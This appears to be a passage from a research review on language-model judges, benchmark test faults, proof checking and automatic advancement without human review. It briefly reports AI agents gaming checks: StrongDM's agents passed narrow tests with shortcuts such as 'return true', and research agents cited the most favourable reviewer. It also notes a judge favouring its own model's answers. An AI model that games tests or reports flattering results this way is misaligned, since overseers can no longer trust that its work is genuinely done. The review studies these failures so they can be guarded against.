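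In clinical work, experts provide the reference labels, and they often disagree. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) studied answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The sample had 524 query-response pairs, each with up to six responses from five language models and local clinicians. Six other Rwandan clinicians rated the responses from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, possible harm and understanding of the local context. The raters worked in groups and discussed any scores that differed by more than one point.

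Five language models rated the same responses. Williams and colleagues counted a judge as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95 percent probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs. They also estimated how much a response's length affected its ratings. In the table, a length effect of 2 means each additional standard deviation of length doubles the odds of a higher rating.

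| Rater | Criteria matched, of 11 | Main tendency | Length effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsher on 8 criteria | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | More lenient on 8 criteria | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed | 1.98 |
| Clinicians | – | – | 1.20 |

The best judge cost about $0.12 per response, while each clinician received $9.17. A team could afford to score every candidate with it, but matching four criteria is weak support for relying on the scores alone.

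The study compares the judges' average scores with clinicians' averages, which matter more for certifying an answer than for choosing one. A judge could match every average and still rank the individual responses at random. Claude came closest to the clinicians' averages, but it favoured long responses much more than they did, despite instructions to ignore length. GPT-5 was too harsh, but its preference for length was about the same as the clinicians'. GPT-5 might therefore be the better judge for choosing among answers, but the study did not test this.

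The correlations between raters' rankings are more relevant to choosing among answers, though they mix differences between questions with differences between answers to the same question. The average correlation (Kendall's tau-b, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation) was 0.24 between a judge and a clinician, 0.37 between two clinicians and 0.51 between two judges. The clinicians' discussions probably raised their agreement with one another. The judges agreed much less with the clinicians than with one another, so their high agreement is not evidence that they were right.

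On potential demographic bias, nearly every judge gave nearly every response a perfect score, while the clinicians saw problems in some. The judges' scores on this criterion would therefore hardly affect a ranking. Averaging the judges did not solve this. A panel that weighted the judges equally matched the clinicians on one criterion. Fitted weights raised that to five, but Williams and colleagues fitted them to the same clinicians' scores.

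When the judges scored responses in Kinyarwanda instead of English, GPT-5's and MedGemma's scores were further from the clinicians', Claude's changed little, and GPT-OSS's were closer. A team that serves users in several languages would need to audit the judge in each one.

The clinicians may not have been neutral either. They were much more likely than not to rate other clinicians' responses above those by language models. The clinician-written responses may have suited local practice better, or the raters may have favoured a familiar style.

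### Judges with an expert's diagnosis

Judges did better in a study that gave them the experts' conclusions. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) used 300 cases from South African public hospitals. Pairs of specialists diagnosed each case, then used their own diagnoses to score those made by language models and ward doctors. Three models did the same scoring with the specialists' diagnoses and reasoning in the prompt.

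The models gave lower scores than the specialists but put the diagnoses in a broadly similar order. Their average agreed with the specialists at least as well as a second group of doctors did, although some of the differences could be due to chance. The models together also made fewer dangerous errors. Of the diagnoses that the specialists considered risky for the patient, the models rated 4.2 percent as much safer, compared with 16.7 percent for the second group. That group rescored only 30 diagnoses, so it made at most five of these errors.

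The reference diagnosis probably explains much of the contrast with Rwanda, where the judges had a general rubric and four examples. Williams and colleagues point to a similar contrast with OpenAI's HealthBench, which uses criteria specific to each case and where GPT-4.1 reportedly matched doctors on all 34 criteria evaluated. Zhang and colleagues' best-of-N gains on medical questions also came from judges with a rubric for each question. A deployed system seldom has an expert's diagnosis for a new patient, so we can infer little from the South African result about judges without such help.

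### Newer judges on clinical work

The Rwandan and South African studies used judges from 2025. Three studies from the summer and autumn of 2026 tested newer judges, with mixed results.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat comparisons that medical specialists had made between answers from different AI systems. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on which system was best but not on the order of the rest. Their average rank correlations with the specialists were −0.20 for GPT-5.5, 0.47 for Gemini and 0.27 for Claude. If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.47 would mean agreeing with the specialists on the order of about 73 percent of pairs of systems, and −0.20 would mean agreeing on 40 percent. GPT-5.5 also strongly preferred its own answers. These figures measure how well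 the judges rank systems, which is usually easier than choosing among answers to one question.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports more favourable results on some tasks. On one set of diagnostic cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians' scores 82 percent of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 77 percent of the time. On cases from an emergency department, the figures were 91 and 92 percent. But no untuned model matched the physicians on all five tasks. On a third set of cases, the average score was 74 percent from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 57 percent from Claude, so a threshold chosen for one of these judges would be badly wrong for the other. Unlike the study of specialists' comparisons, this one found no systematic preference among judges for their own model's answers.

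Unanimous approval by strong judges is not enough to certify a clinical answer. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged whether responses to cases that left out important facts were appropriate or overconfident. All four approved 31 responses. The stricter of two clinicians agreed on 74 percent of these, and the more lenient one on 84 percent. With only 31 responses, the stricter clinician's true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 57 to 86 percent. When only two or three of the four judges approved, the stricter clinician accepted at most a third of the responses.

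## How well judges choose among code, proofs and research

A program can run a patch's tests or check every step of a formal proof, so selection in software and mathematics often begins with a check that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. In several recent studies, experts reviewed work that had passed an automated check and rejected much of it, either because it was wrong or because it was correct but not what was asked for.

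### Patches that pass their tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch for each issue, and the patch counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these test results with the judgments of project maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would in real life, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know which patches were AI-written.

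Five models each attempted 95 issues. METR's figures imply that 56 percent of their patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged 37 percent of those that passed. If maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed, as METR assumed, picking at random among the passing patches would yield a mergeable one 37 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent when picking among all patches.

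Some of the rejections reflect the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68 percent of the human patches. METR adjusts for this by dividing the AI figure by 68 percent, which gives 55 percent, and concludes that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the passing patches. Because the baseline comes from only 47 human patches, the adjusted figure could be anywhere from 47 to 69 percent. The gap also appears on a looser standard, with maintainers rating about 57 percent of the passing AI patches as at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable, compared with 85 percent of the human ones.

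Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem, some because they broke unrelated code, and some because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A judge that reads the patch could catch poor style, which tests don't measure. For instance, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of issues (61 and 63), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. Catching a patch that passes its tests without fixing the problem is harder and requires better tests or a very careful reading.

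METR studied whether maintainers would accept individual patches, so its results don't show how well a judge would choose among several patches for the same issue. Unlike human contributors, the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the human patches in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, so the results may differ for newer agents and larger changes.

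### Tests that reject correct patches

A good patch can fail its tests when the tests or the problem description are faulty. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 (59.4 percent). Those 82 alone make up 16 percent of the benchmark.

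In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails immediately. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for functionality missing from the description. For example, the tests for one problem cover three faults, but its description mentions only one, in a mathematical function.

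METR found far fewer wrongful rejections. When its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one on only 1 of 27 issues. The two findings are compatible, because a patch that fails a faulty test may also be wrong for other reasons, and OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. METR's sample is also small, so the true rate could be as high as 19 percent.

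Faulty tests can reward memory instead of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Using a test like this to choose among candidates would favour one from a model that had seen the original fix.

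OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others had such low coverage that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers identified low coverage as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent-assisted review.

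The best models pass 80.3 percent of these tasks. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percent must be both broken and passed. A pass on one of those could result from a good patch, an incomplete fix, a lucky guess at an unstated requirement or memory of the original code.

Audits that start from failures find tests that are too strict more easily than tests that are too lenient, because a test that wrongly accepts a patch leaves no failure to investigate. A team that uses tests to accept or reject patches should therefore read a sample of the patches that pass. It should also read any test that every candidate fails.

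### Proofs checked by a language model

The mathematician Paul Erdős left a large collection of unsolved problems, and the website ErdosProblems.com tracks which are still open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe an attempt on the 700 that the site listed as open in December 2025. Their agent, Aletheia, uses Google's Gemini Deep Think to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and includes a verifier that checks them in the same form. Mathematicians then graded the answers that the verifier had passed:

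| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers the mathematicians could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem as intended | 13 |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 4 |

The verifier reduced the number of answers to read by 70 percent, which made the project feasible for a small team. But its approval was weak evidence that an answer was correct, since 68.5 percent of the graded answers were fundamentally flawed. How many correct answers it rejected is unknown, because the team could not evaluate the answers to all 700 problems.

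Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to ask, and many of these solutions were trivial. A judge asked only whether each proof was valid would have accepted all 50. In most cases, the agent misinterpreted an ambiguous term because its prompt did not include the website's definitions. Including them would probably have prevented many of these failures.

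Checking whether a result was new took more work than checking the proofs. The team once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as they and outside experts found earlier work. The experts also sometimes disagreed about whether a proof was correct. Of the five mathematicians who graded the agent's first answer to problem 1051, one rejected it because it justified an important step by citing "standard comparison theorems", which the other four thought was acceptable. They couldn't agree after discussing it, so the paper uses a proof from another run.

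### Formal proofs and what they establish

A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof written in Lean. Lean should reject every false proof, however many candidates the system generates, so extra attempts use more computation but do not make a false proof more likely to be chosen. Once Lean accepts two proofs of the same statement, a judge is useful only for comparing secondary qualities such as clarity.

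*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, warns that screening by a language model, expert review and checking by a proof assistant's kernel support different claims. The number of Erdős problems an AI system has "solved" therefore depends on which of these checks a solution must pass.

Some benchmarks avoid both Lean and human graders by providing a separate checking program for each problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which states open problems in Lean, explains that this approach has limited use because a program can check a specific mathematical object, such as a proposed counterexample, but most open problems require a proof of a general statement. The programs can also be wrong. In July 2026, one such benchmark dropped two problems because their checkers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

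Lean shifts much of the risk of error from the proof to the formal statement. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, says that some of its formal statements probably don't match the conjectures they represent, and that the mismatched ones are probably easier to settle. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are mismatched, and a system proves half of those but only 5 percent of the rest. It will produce about 73 valid proofs, about a third of them for mismatched statements. The actual share may be smaller. *OEIS Open* cites an earlier project in which people reviewed all 44 conjectures that an AI system had resolved and found no mismatches, which suggests a rate below about 7 percent for that project.

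Even an accurately copied problem statement can be wrong. Aletheia solved problem 75 as given on the website, which had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts found that Erdős himself had misstated it. A formal proof also doesn't show that a result is new. GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Lean system Aristotle found a counterexample that settled problem 397, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that the same problem had appeared in a 2012 Chinese test for selecting Olympiad contestants.

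In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. A mathematician can run a Lean proof and concentrate on whether the definitions and final statement are right, but has to follow the whole argument when there is no Lean proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes another evaluation, in which thirty experts refereed 39 proofs written in ordinary language, with two or three experts per proof. Refereeing all 722 manuscripts to that standard would take between 1,400 and 2,200 reports. The high failure rate in the earlier Erdős project is not a good guide to this release, which came from a much newer model.

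### Tournaments of research hypotheses

The only direct test of a research idea is to carry it out, which can take months. Google's Co-Scientist, a system of Gemini-based agents, instead has a judge compare hypotheses in pairs and ranks them by the resulting Elo ratings. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agents propose and criticise hypotheses, and use the patterns of wins and losses to improve them. Having the judge stage a scientific debate before choosing improved the ranking and reduced position bias.

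Gottweis and colleagues divided Co-Scientist's output for 203 research goals into ten equal periods of running time. Both the best rating and the average rating of the top ten rose over time. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually earned higher ratings than those of other models and the experts' own best guesses.

Co-Scientist produces those ratings itself and uses the comparisons behind them to guide its revisions. The ratings could therefore have risen because the hypotheses improved, or because the system got better at producing text that its judge rates highly. The comparison with experts is also weaker if the experts' guesses were less elaborate than the system's proposals, since many judges give elaborate answers higher ratings.

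As an independent check, experts rated proposals from several AI systems for 11 research goals without knowing which system wrote each one. They gave Co-Scientist the highest average scores for novelty and impact. This is evidence for choosing Co-Scientist over the other systems, although 11 goals is a small sample. The comparison did not test whether Co-Scientist's higher-rated hypotheses for a given goal are better than its lower-rated ones.

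Laboratory experiments gave more direct evidence about the ideas. Several drugs that Co-Scientist proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia killed cancer cells at concentrations that doctors could realistically use. The system also proposed an explanation for how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species, and this explanation matched a finding that a research group had not yet published.

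These successes show that the system can produce good hypotheses, but not how much its ranking contributed. Experts took part in all three laboratory projects and helped choose which drug candidates to test. In a direct test of the ranking, a laboratory would test both high-rated and low-rated hypotheses without knowing the ratings, and the results would then be compared. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that the important question about Co-Scientist is which level of claim its validation supports. A drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish deserves further study, but most of the work needed to show that it helps patients still has to be done.

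Another system ranks finished research rather than ideas. The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* describes a tool that scores biology preprints for originality and validity. Its developers applied it to 57,455 papers. Among nearly 3,000 that were later published in journals, papers with higher scores tended to appear in higher-ranked journals. The scores therefore tended to agree with the decisions of editors and peer reviewers, which are also only estimates of quality. Because the papers covered many subjects, this is weak evidence that the score could pick the best of several reports on the same question.

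### Agents that review their own research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, compared automated reviews of agent-written papers with reviews by researchers who had studied the same questions. They took the central questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting changes in tabular data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for NeurIPS, a leading conference.

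Both authors rejected the agents' work, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1. They criticised poorly justified experiments, conclusions the evidence did not support and writing that was hard to follow. The authors knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. However, a second attempt at one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults.

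Each agent could send its draft to three outside reviewing tools and to a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. The model's reviews never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and they identified many of the faults that the authors later found. But they listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research.

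These reviews agreed with Kirgis and colleagues that the papers should be rejected, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, two bad papers cannot show whether an automated reviewer recognises a good one. The reviewers also disagreed with one another. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An agent that can consult several judges can also benefit from a judge's mistakes by relying on the most favourable one.

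The agents were also poor at choosing which ideas to pursue. They began with ambitious hypotheses similar to the original authors', but abandoned them after small experiments that could easily have missed a real effect. If an experiment has only a 30 percent chance of detecting a real effect, dropping ideas after one negative result will discard 70 percent of the good ones. The researchers had tried to prevent this by requiring 48 hours of exploration before writing, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient, but the persona agent stopped exploring after five hours.

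The human verdicts in this study were more careful than ordinary peer review. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected roughly half of those accepted in the first. Conference acceptance is therefore a noisy label for testing a judge, particularly if a developer submits many AI-written papers and reports only the successes.

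Newer models are much better at finding errors when asked to look for them. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes a preprint in which a team led by Ruslan Rust tested 15 models on medical papers with deliberate errors from a 2008 study. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96 percent of the errors, and even the weakest model found more than half. The 607 human reviewers in the 2008 study had found 27 percent.

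The comparison is unfair to the human reviewers, because nobody asked them to list every error and some may have stopped after finding one that justified rejection. A high detection rate also doesn't show that a model can rank papers. A judge that reports ten serious flaws in every paper may find all the planted errors, but it won't distinguish a sound paper from a bad one. To choose among papers, a judge must also avoid false alarms and recognise which errors matter.

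### Judging peer reviews

King and Worthington (2026) compared AI-written peer reviews with human ones. Times Higher Education reports that they took 134 reviews of 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays its reviewers and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write an equivalent for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged each pair and chose the AI-written review every time. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and chose the AI-written one 87 percent of the time.

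If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87 percent means 26 of 30 verdicts. Treating those verdicts as independent gives a range of about 69 to 96 percent for the true rate. The real uncertainty is greater, because the verdicts cover only ten pairs. The editors' preference is still important evidence that the result does not depend entirely on one model's tendency to favor another model's writing.

Musgrave, an academic who criticised the study in a newsletter, raises the more serious objection that neither the editors nor GPT-5.5 saw the papers under review. They could assess whether a review was clear, detailed and faithful to the service's criteria, but not whether its criticisms were true. A review that invented a flaw in the statistics could look as good as one that found a real flaw. Musgrave also points out that the study had no placebo test to separate the form of a review from its substance,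 and that a good human reviewer may concentrate on the one or two problems that should decide the verdict on a paper.

Using different companies' models to write and judge the reviews reduces the risk of self-preference, but both models may still favor thorough-looking text, and so may the editors. A stronger test would give the judges the papers and include some reviews with plausible but false criticisms. If GPT-5.5 still preferred those reviews, its perfect record would mostly reflect how the reviews were presented.

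## Arguments for and against advancing the winner without human review

Experts rejected many of the patches and proofs they read, even though these had passed automated checks. Having a person read each winner before it advances is a safeguard, but reading takes time and people make mistakes too. Without human review, one team might advance whatever the judge scores highest, while another might first run the winner through checks that don't depend on the judge, such as a test suite written years earlier. Several objections to advancing winners automatically apply only to teams that rely on the judge's score alone.

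### More output than people can read

The simplest argument for automatic advance is that people cannot read everything AI systems now produce. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year with the help of AI. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had risen only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

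| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review containing a human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares and the growth in volume start from the same period, people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

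A shortage of reviewers may lead a company to stop reading its code, but it doesn't make doing so safe. At the company studied, the code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. They advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to monitor the code that people no longer read.

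### How many errors reviewers catch

Skipping human review does less harm if reviewers would have missed the errors anyway. Several experiments have measured whether reviewers miss errors, including one reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024).

Twenty-nine developers reviewed short programs with planted faults. Working alone, they found a median of 50 percent of the faults. When they started from a review by GPT-4 that already listed 42 percent of the faults on average, the median was still 50 percent. They kept most of GPT-4's comments and looked mainly at the lines it had commented on.

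Reviewers can also defer to a machine that is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The percentages of mammograms rated correctly were:

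| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

This tendency to trust automated output over contrary evidence is called automation bias. Even the most experienced radiologists in the experiment were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated, so the figures don't predict the error rate with a real product.

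*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts notice a judge's mistakes. Twelve experts scored 12 teaching videos, then saw a language-model judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some scores with planted errors, each at least two points from the judge's real score on a five-point scale. The experts caught 44 percent of the 26 valid planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the sound scores. If those rates held for 1,000 scores, 50 of them wrong, the experts would catch 22 errors, miss 28 and raise 95 false alarms, so about four in five of their objections would be mistaken.

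The code-review and mammogram results are a good reason to distrust a quick approval, but reviewers did better in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), where participants made their own identification before seeing an AI recommendation. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0 percent of the time, and cadets at the United States Military Academy did so 3.9 percent of the time. The comparison is loose because the task was very different from reading mammograms, but the result fits the warning in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) that people tend to rubber-stamp a verdict they see before forming their own.

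Dong and colleagues' experts also scored the videos before seeing the judge's scores, which may have helped them recognise the planted errors. Automation bias will therefore probably do less harm in a system that collects a reviewer's own verdict first than in one that only asks whether the reviewer agrees with the judge.

How well people review AI outputs also depends on how much effort checking takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when a correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. Easier checking may explain the better results in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people checked whether debt cases met the legal requirements for a ruling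 against a defendant who had not responded. An assistant that supplied citations improved their accuracy by 6.0 percent and cut their reviewing time by more than 25 percent.

Specialists can also catch serious errors in difficult work. In the randomised trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 percent of a model's responses. They identified most of the fabrications, and assessments made with the model's help had fewer errors overall. The 6.5 percent includes only fabrications that the cardiologists reported, so it leaves out any they missed.

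The NeurIPS experiments found that human reviewers also disagree with one another, which may be a reason to prefer a consistent judge. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) counters that human errors are spread across many people, while a widely used model repeats the same errors everywhere. A trick that fools the model will therefore keep working, even though it might fail on a different human reviewer. One advantage of a shared error is that a team can correct it for all later decisions once someone finds it, but finding it requires people to keep reading at least a sample of what the judge approves.

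### Cost, delay and cheap corrections

Review may also cost more than the errors it prevents. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through an example in which an AI system drafts a brief containing nine financial figures. Checking one figure takes 3 minutes, and an error that gets through costs 10 hours. Checking all nine takes 27 minutes, so it pays only if the share of drafts with an error exceeds

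27 / 600 = 4.5 percent.

This assumes that a full check catches every error. If it caught only half, the threshold would double to 9 percent.

The same example supports a light check. Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as the reviewer, caught 32 percent of the defective drafts when it looked up one figure, 48 percent with three and 100 percent with nine. At those prices, a single lookup saves more than it costs once the error rate exceeds 3 / (0.32 × 600), or 1.6 percent. The test used only 25 defective drafts for each number of lookups, and a human reviewer might choose worse figures to check. Still, a team that can't read everything closely may be able to check the riskiest part briefly.

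Human review also causes delays. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging than comparable ones. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) argues from experience at OpenAI that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

That is true only if someone notices the error soon and the correction undoes the harm. Reverting patch C, which recorded false dates in the opening example, takes a minute and prevents new false dates, but it doesn't show which stored dates are false. A payment, a leaked password or medical advice that someone has followed is even harder to reverse. The argument that errors are easy to correct is therefore much stronger for automatic advance in an internal tool with good monitoring than in a customer database.

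### Teams that ship code nobody has read

Three accounts from 2026 describe what teams do instead of reading the code. Lopopolo's team used OpenAI's Codex to write all of an internal product, about a million lines in five months. The team grew from three engineers to seven and merged about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. These averaged roughly 670 lines, so an engineer reading 400 lines an hour would have spent nearly six hours a day on review.

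Human review was optional. Other agents reviewed each change, and Codex revised it until they approved. Automated rules rejected code that violated the product's architecture. Codex could also run the application, read its logs and record a video of a bug before and after the fix. It referred decisions that needed human judgment to a person.

The software company StrongDM goes further, with a rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). The company's agents soon began passing narrow tests with shortcuts such as `return true`, so StrongDM wrote scenarios of what users need to do. These are often stored outside the codebase, where an agent can't rewrite them to suit its code. StrongDM runs the software through the scenarios against copies of outside services such as Slack and Okta, and a language model assesses whether the result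 would satisfy the user.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in Rust. Anthropic, which owns Bun, supplied the model. Claude added more than a million lines in 11 days, and two other copies of Claude reviewed every change. The reviewers saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks on each platform, had to pass on all six platforms. Sumner read samples of Claude's output and merged the code before he was confident enough to release it. Users could try a preview version before the release.

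Jiacai Liu (2026) objected soon after the merge that no person had read the whole codebase and that tests cover only known behaviour on known paths. Later events partly support the objection. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a placeholder value that cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. A comment in the code labelled the value as a placeholder, so a careful reader could have caught an error that the tests and AI reviewers missed. However, the new version fixes 128 bugs that can be reproduced in the old one.

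These accounts are good evidence that a team can ship working software without reading all of its code, but weak evidence that quality doesn't suffer. Each author describes their own product, OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models involved, and none of the teams compared its results with the same work under human review. None of the teams relied on a judge's score alone. Bun had the most independent safeguard, a test suite that predated the new code. At OpenAI, Codex wrote both the tests and the product, so the same misunderstanding could affect both.

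### Work with a formal check

When a program can verify an output completely, as Lean does with formal proofs, having a person read every step may add little. The counterargument is that people still have to confirm that a proof answers the intended question, and most of the technically correct solutions in the Erdős project did not.

Formal checks can still greatly reduce the reading. The compiler for Rust, Bun's new language, rejects many memory errors, except in sections that programmers mark as unsafe. In July 2026, these sections made up about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust. At 400 lines an hour, reading only the unsafe code would take about 68 hours, compared with 1,950 hours for all the Rust code. It would take somewhat longer in practice because a reader also needs to understand the surrounding code. This reading would target memory errors and could easily miss mistakes such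 as the filename placeholder.

### Flattering scores and shared blind spots

There are two sound objections to advancing the winner without human review. The winner's score is the one most likely to contain an error in its favour (the winner's curse), and finishing first shows only that it beat the other candidates. Scoring the winner again with a method that makes different errors addresses the first objection, and a pass/fail test validated against reference labels can establish whether the winner is good enough. A team with both checks could still advance winners automatically, so the objections count only against treating the winning score as proof of quality.

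A more difficult objection is that a judge built like the generator may share its misconceptions, in which case a fresh judgment from the same model repeats the error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this with small Python functions, each containing one planted bug. When Claude reviewed functions from its own model family, it passed one faulty implementation in all five runs. Each time, it raised a plausible concern about sorting but missed the real bug, an incorrect interpolation method. The result shows a weakness but doesn't establish its size, because five misses in five runs are compatible with a true detection rate as high as 45 percent.

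Using reviewers from other families did not reliably solve the problem. With four models from three families, detection rates still ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model and on how much the correct behaviour relied on specialist knowledge. This suggests that some misses came from a lack of information rather than a shared blind spot. A human reviewer who didn't know which interpolation method the business required would probably miss the fault too. In those cases, the remedy is to give the judge a fuller specification or write a test for the requirement.

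Copies of the same model can also catch each other's mistakes. Sumner describes a Claude reviewer that found code that would free the same piece of memory twice, even though the code compiled and looked plausible. Shared blind spots are a reason not to advance a winner on the approval of similar models, but they are not an argument against relying on checks with an independent basis, such as Bun's older tests or a proof assistant. Tests written by the generator's own model are not fully independent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of AI-written pull requests, identifies a central research problem in determining when generated work comes with independent assurance and when it merely passes the uncertainty to the reviewer.

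### Rare harms and accumulating faults

A severe harm that happens rarely has almost no effect on an average score. StrongDM's measure, which McCarthy calls "satisfaction", is the fraction of test runs that would probably satisfy the user. Suppose version A satisfies 97 percent of runs and its failures are all minor. Version B satisfies 98 percent, but one run in a thousand deletes a customer's data. B has the higher score. If a minor failure costs 1 and a deletion costs 1,000, the average costs per run are:

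A: 0.03 × 1 = 0.03

B: 0.019 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.02

B is about 34 times as costly. A gate that rejects any version seen deleting data would keep B from being chosen. Automated testing is also better than a human reader at measuring rare events. McCarthy says StrongDM can run thousands of scenarios an hour, and if 3,000 independent runs produce no deletion, the true deletion rate is probably below one in a thousand.

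But that figure covers only the situations in the scenarios, which someone had to think of. For harms that nobody anticipated, the objection is a reason against all automatic advancement when the possible damage is severe. It also applies to human review, since a reader who finds half of the planted faults will miss many rare ones. Restricting what an output can damage, for instance by denying it permission to delete data, helps whether or not anyone reads the output.

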